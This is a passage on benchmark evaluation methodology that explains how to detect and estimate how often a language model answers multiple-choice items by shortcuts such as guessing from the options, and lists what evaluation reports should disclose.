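A claim about the benchmark as a whole needs less evidence than a claim about a particular item. If the model scores 40% with the question removed and the options in their original order, the guessing formula gives 20%, or about 200 items that it can solve from the options. The other 200 correct answers are luck, so a list of all 400 as guessable items would be half wrong. Requiring a correct choice in all four rotations cuts the expected number of lucky items to about three if the guesses are independent. They may not be, because a model can choose the same wording every time and happen to be right.

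The reverse problem occurs when a pattern is clear overall but not on single items. Llama-3-8B missed the 50% threshold, which Cacioli attributes to the assumption that a model choosing by position would nearly always repeat its letter. Rotating the options changes the whole input, which can switch the model's answer from E to F or G on one item without changing how often it uses each letter overall. Cacioli recommends that such studies use the distribution of answers as the main measure and the classification of single items as a secondary one.

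### When shortcuts are rare

A test with good detection and false-alarm rates can still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose 100 of the model's 1,000 answers are shortcuts, and the evaluator uses the test with 80% detection and 10% false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

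Only 80 of the 170 flagged answers, or 47%, are shortcuts. Honest answers outnumber shortcuts nine to one, so the test's small error rate on honest answers produces more flags than its high success rate on shortcuts. If half of the answers were shortcuts, about 89% of the same test's flags would be correct. The lack of a flag is more reliable in this example, since only 20 of the 830 unflagged answers are shortcuts.

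The evaluator can still estimate how common shortcuts are without knowing which flags are right. If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and r the share of answers flagged,

share of shortcuts = (r − f)/(d − f) = (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 10%.

This estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the 10% rate comes from 20 false alarms in 200 known honest answers, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 15%. As the rate rises across that interval, the estimated share of shortcuts falls from about 14% to 3%, even if the other two numbers are exact. More known honest answers would narrow both ranges.

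A second test can remove false alarms from the list. If it has the same rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will flag 64 of the 80 true cases and 9 of the 90 false ones, so 88% of the answers that both tests flag are shortcuts. However, the pair misses 36 of the 100 shortcuts instead of 20. Independence is also a strong assumption, because two tests that both rely on the length of the options will tend to make the same errors. If the second test repeats half of the first test's false alarms, only 59% of the answers on the final list are shortcuts. Running both tests on the known cases would show how much their errors overlap.

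### What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers can judge a claim about how a model used the options only if the evaluator reports how the tests ran and how often they fail. A useful report gives:

- the model version, its settings, the full prompts and the rule for reading off the answer, including the number of responses that yielded no letter;
- whether the evaluator read raw reasoning traces or summaries;
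- the items left out of each test, with reasons, and the results of human checks on edited items;
- the number of option orders, the baseline for each accuracy and the rate at which answers changed when the prompt stayed the same;
- results for each item in each condition, so that others can make paired comparisons;
- the thresholds, and whether the evaluator fixed them before seeing the data;
- detection and false-alarm rates with the number of known cases behind them, and how the evaluator built or labelled those cases;
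- the processes that the chosen tests can't tell apart.
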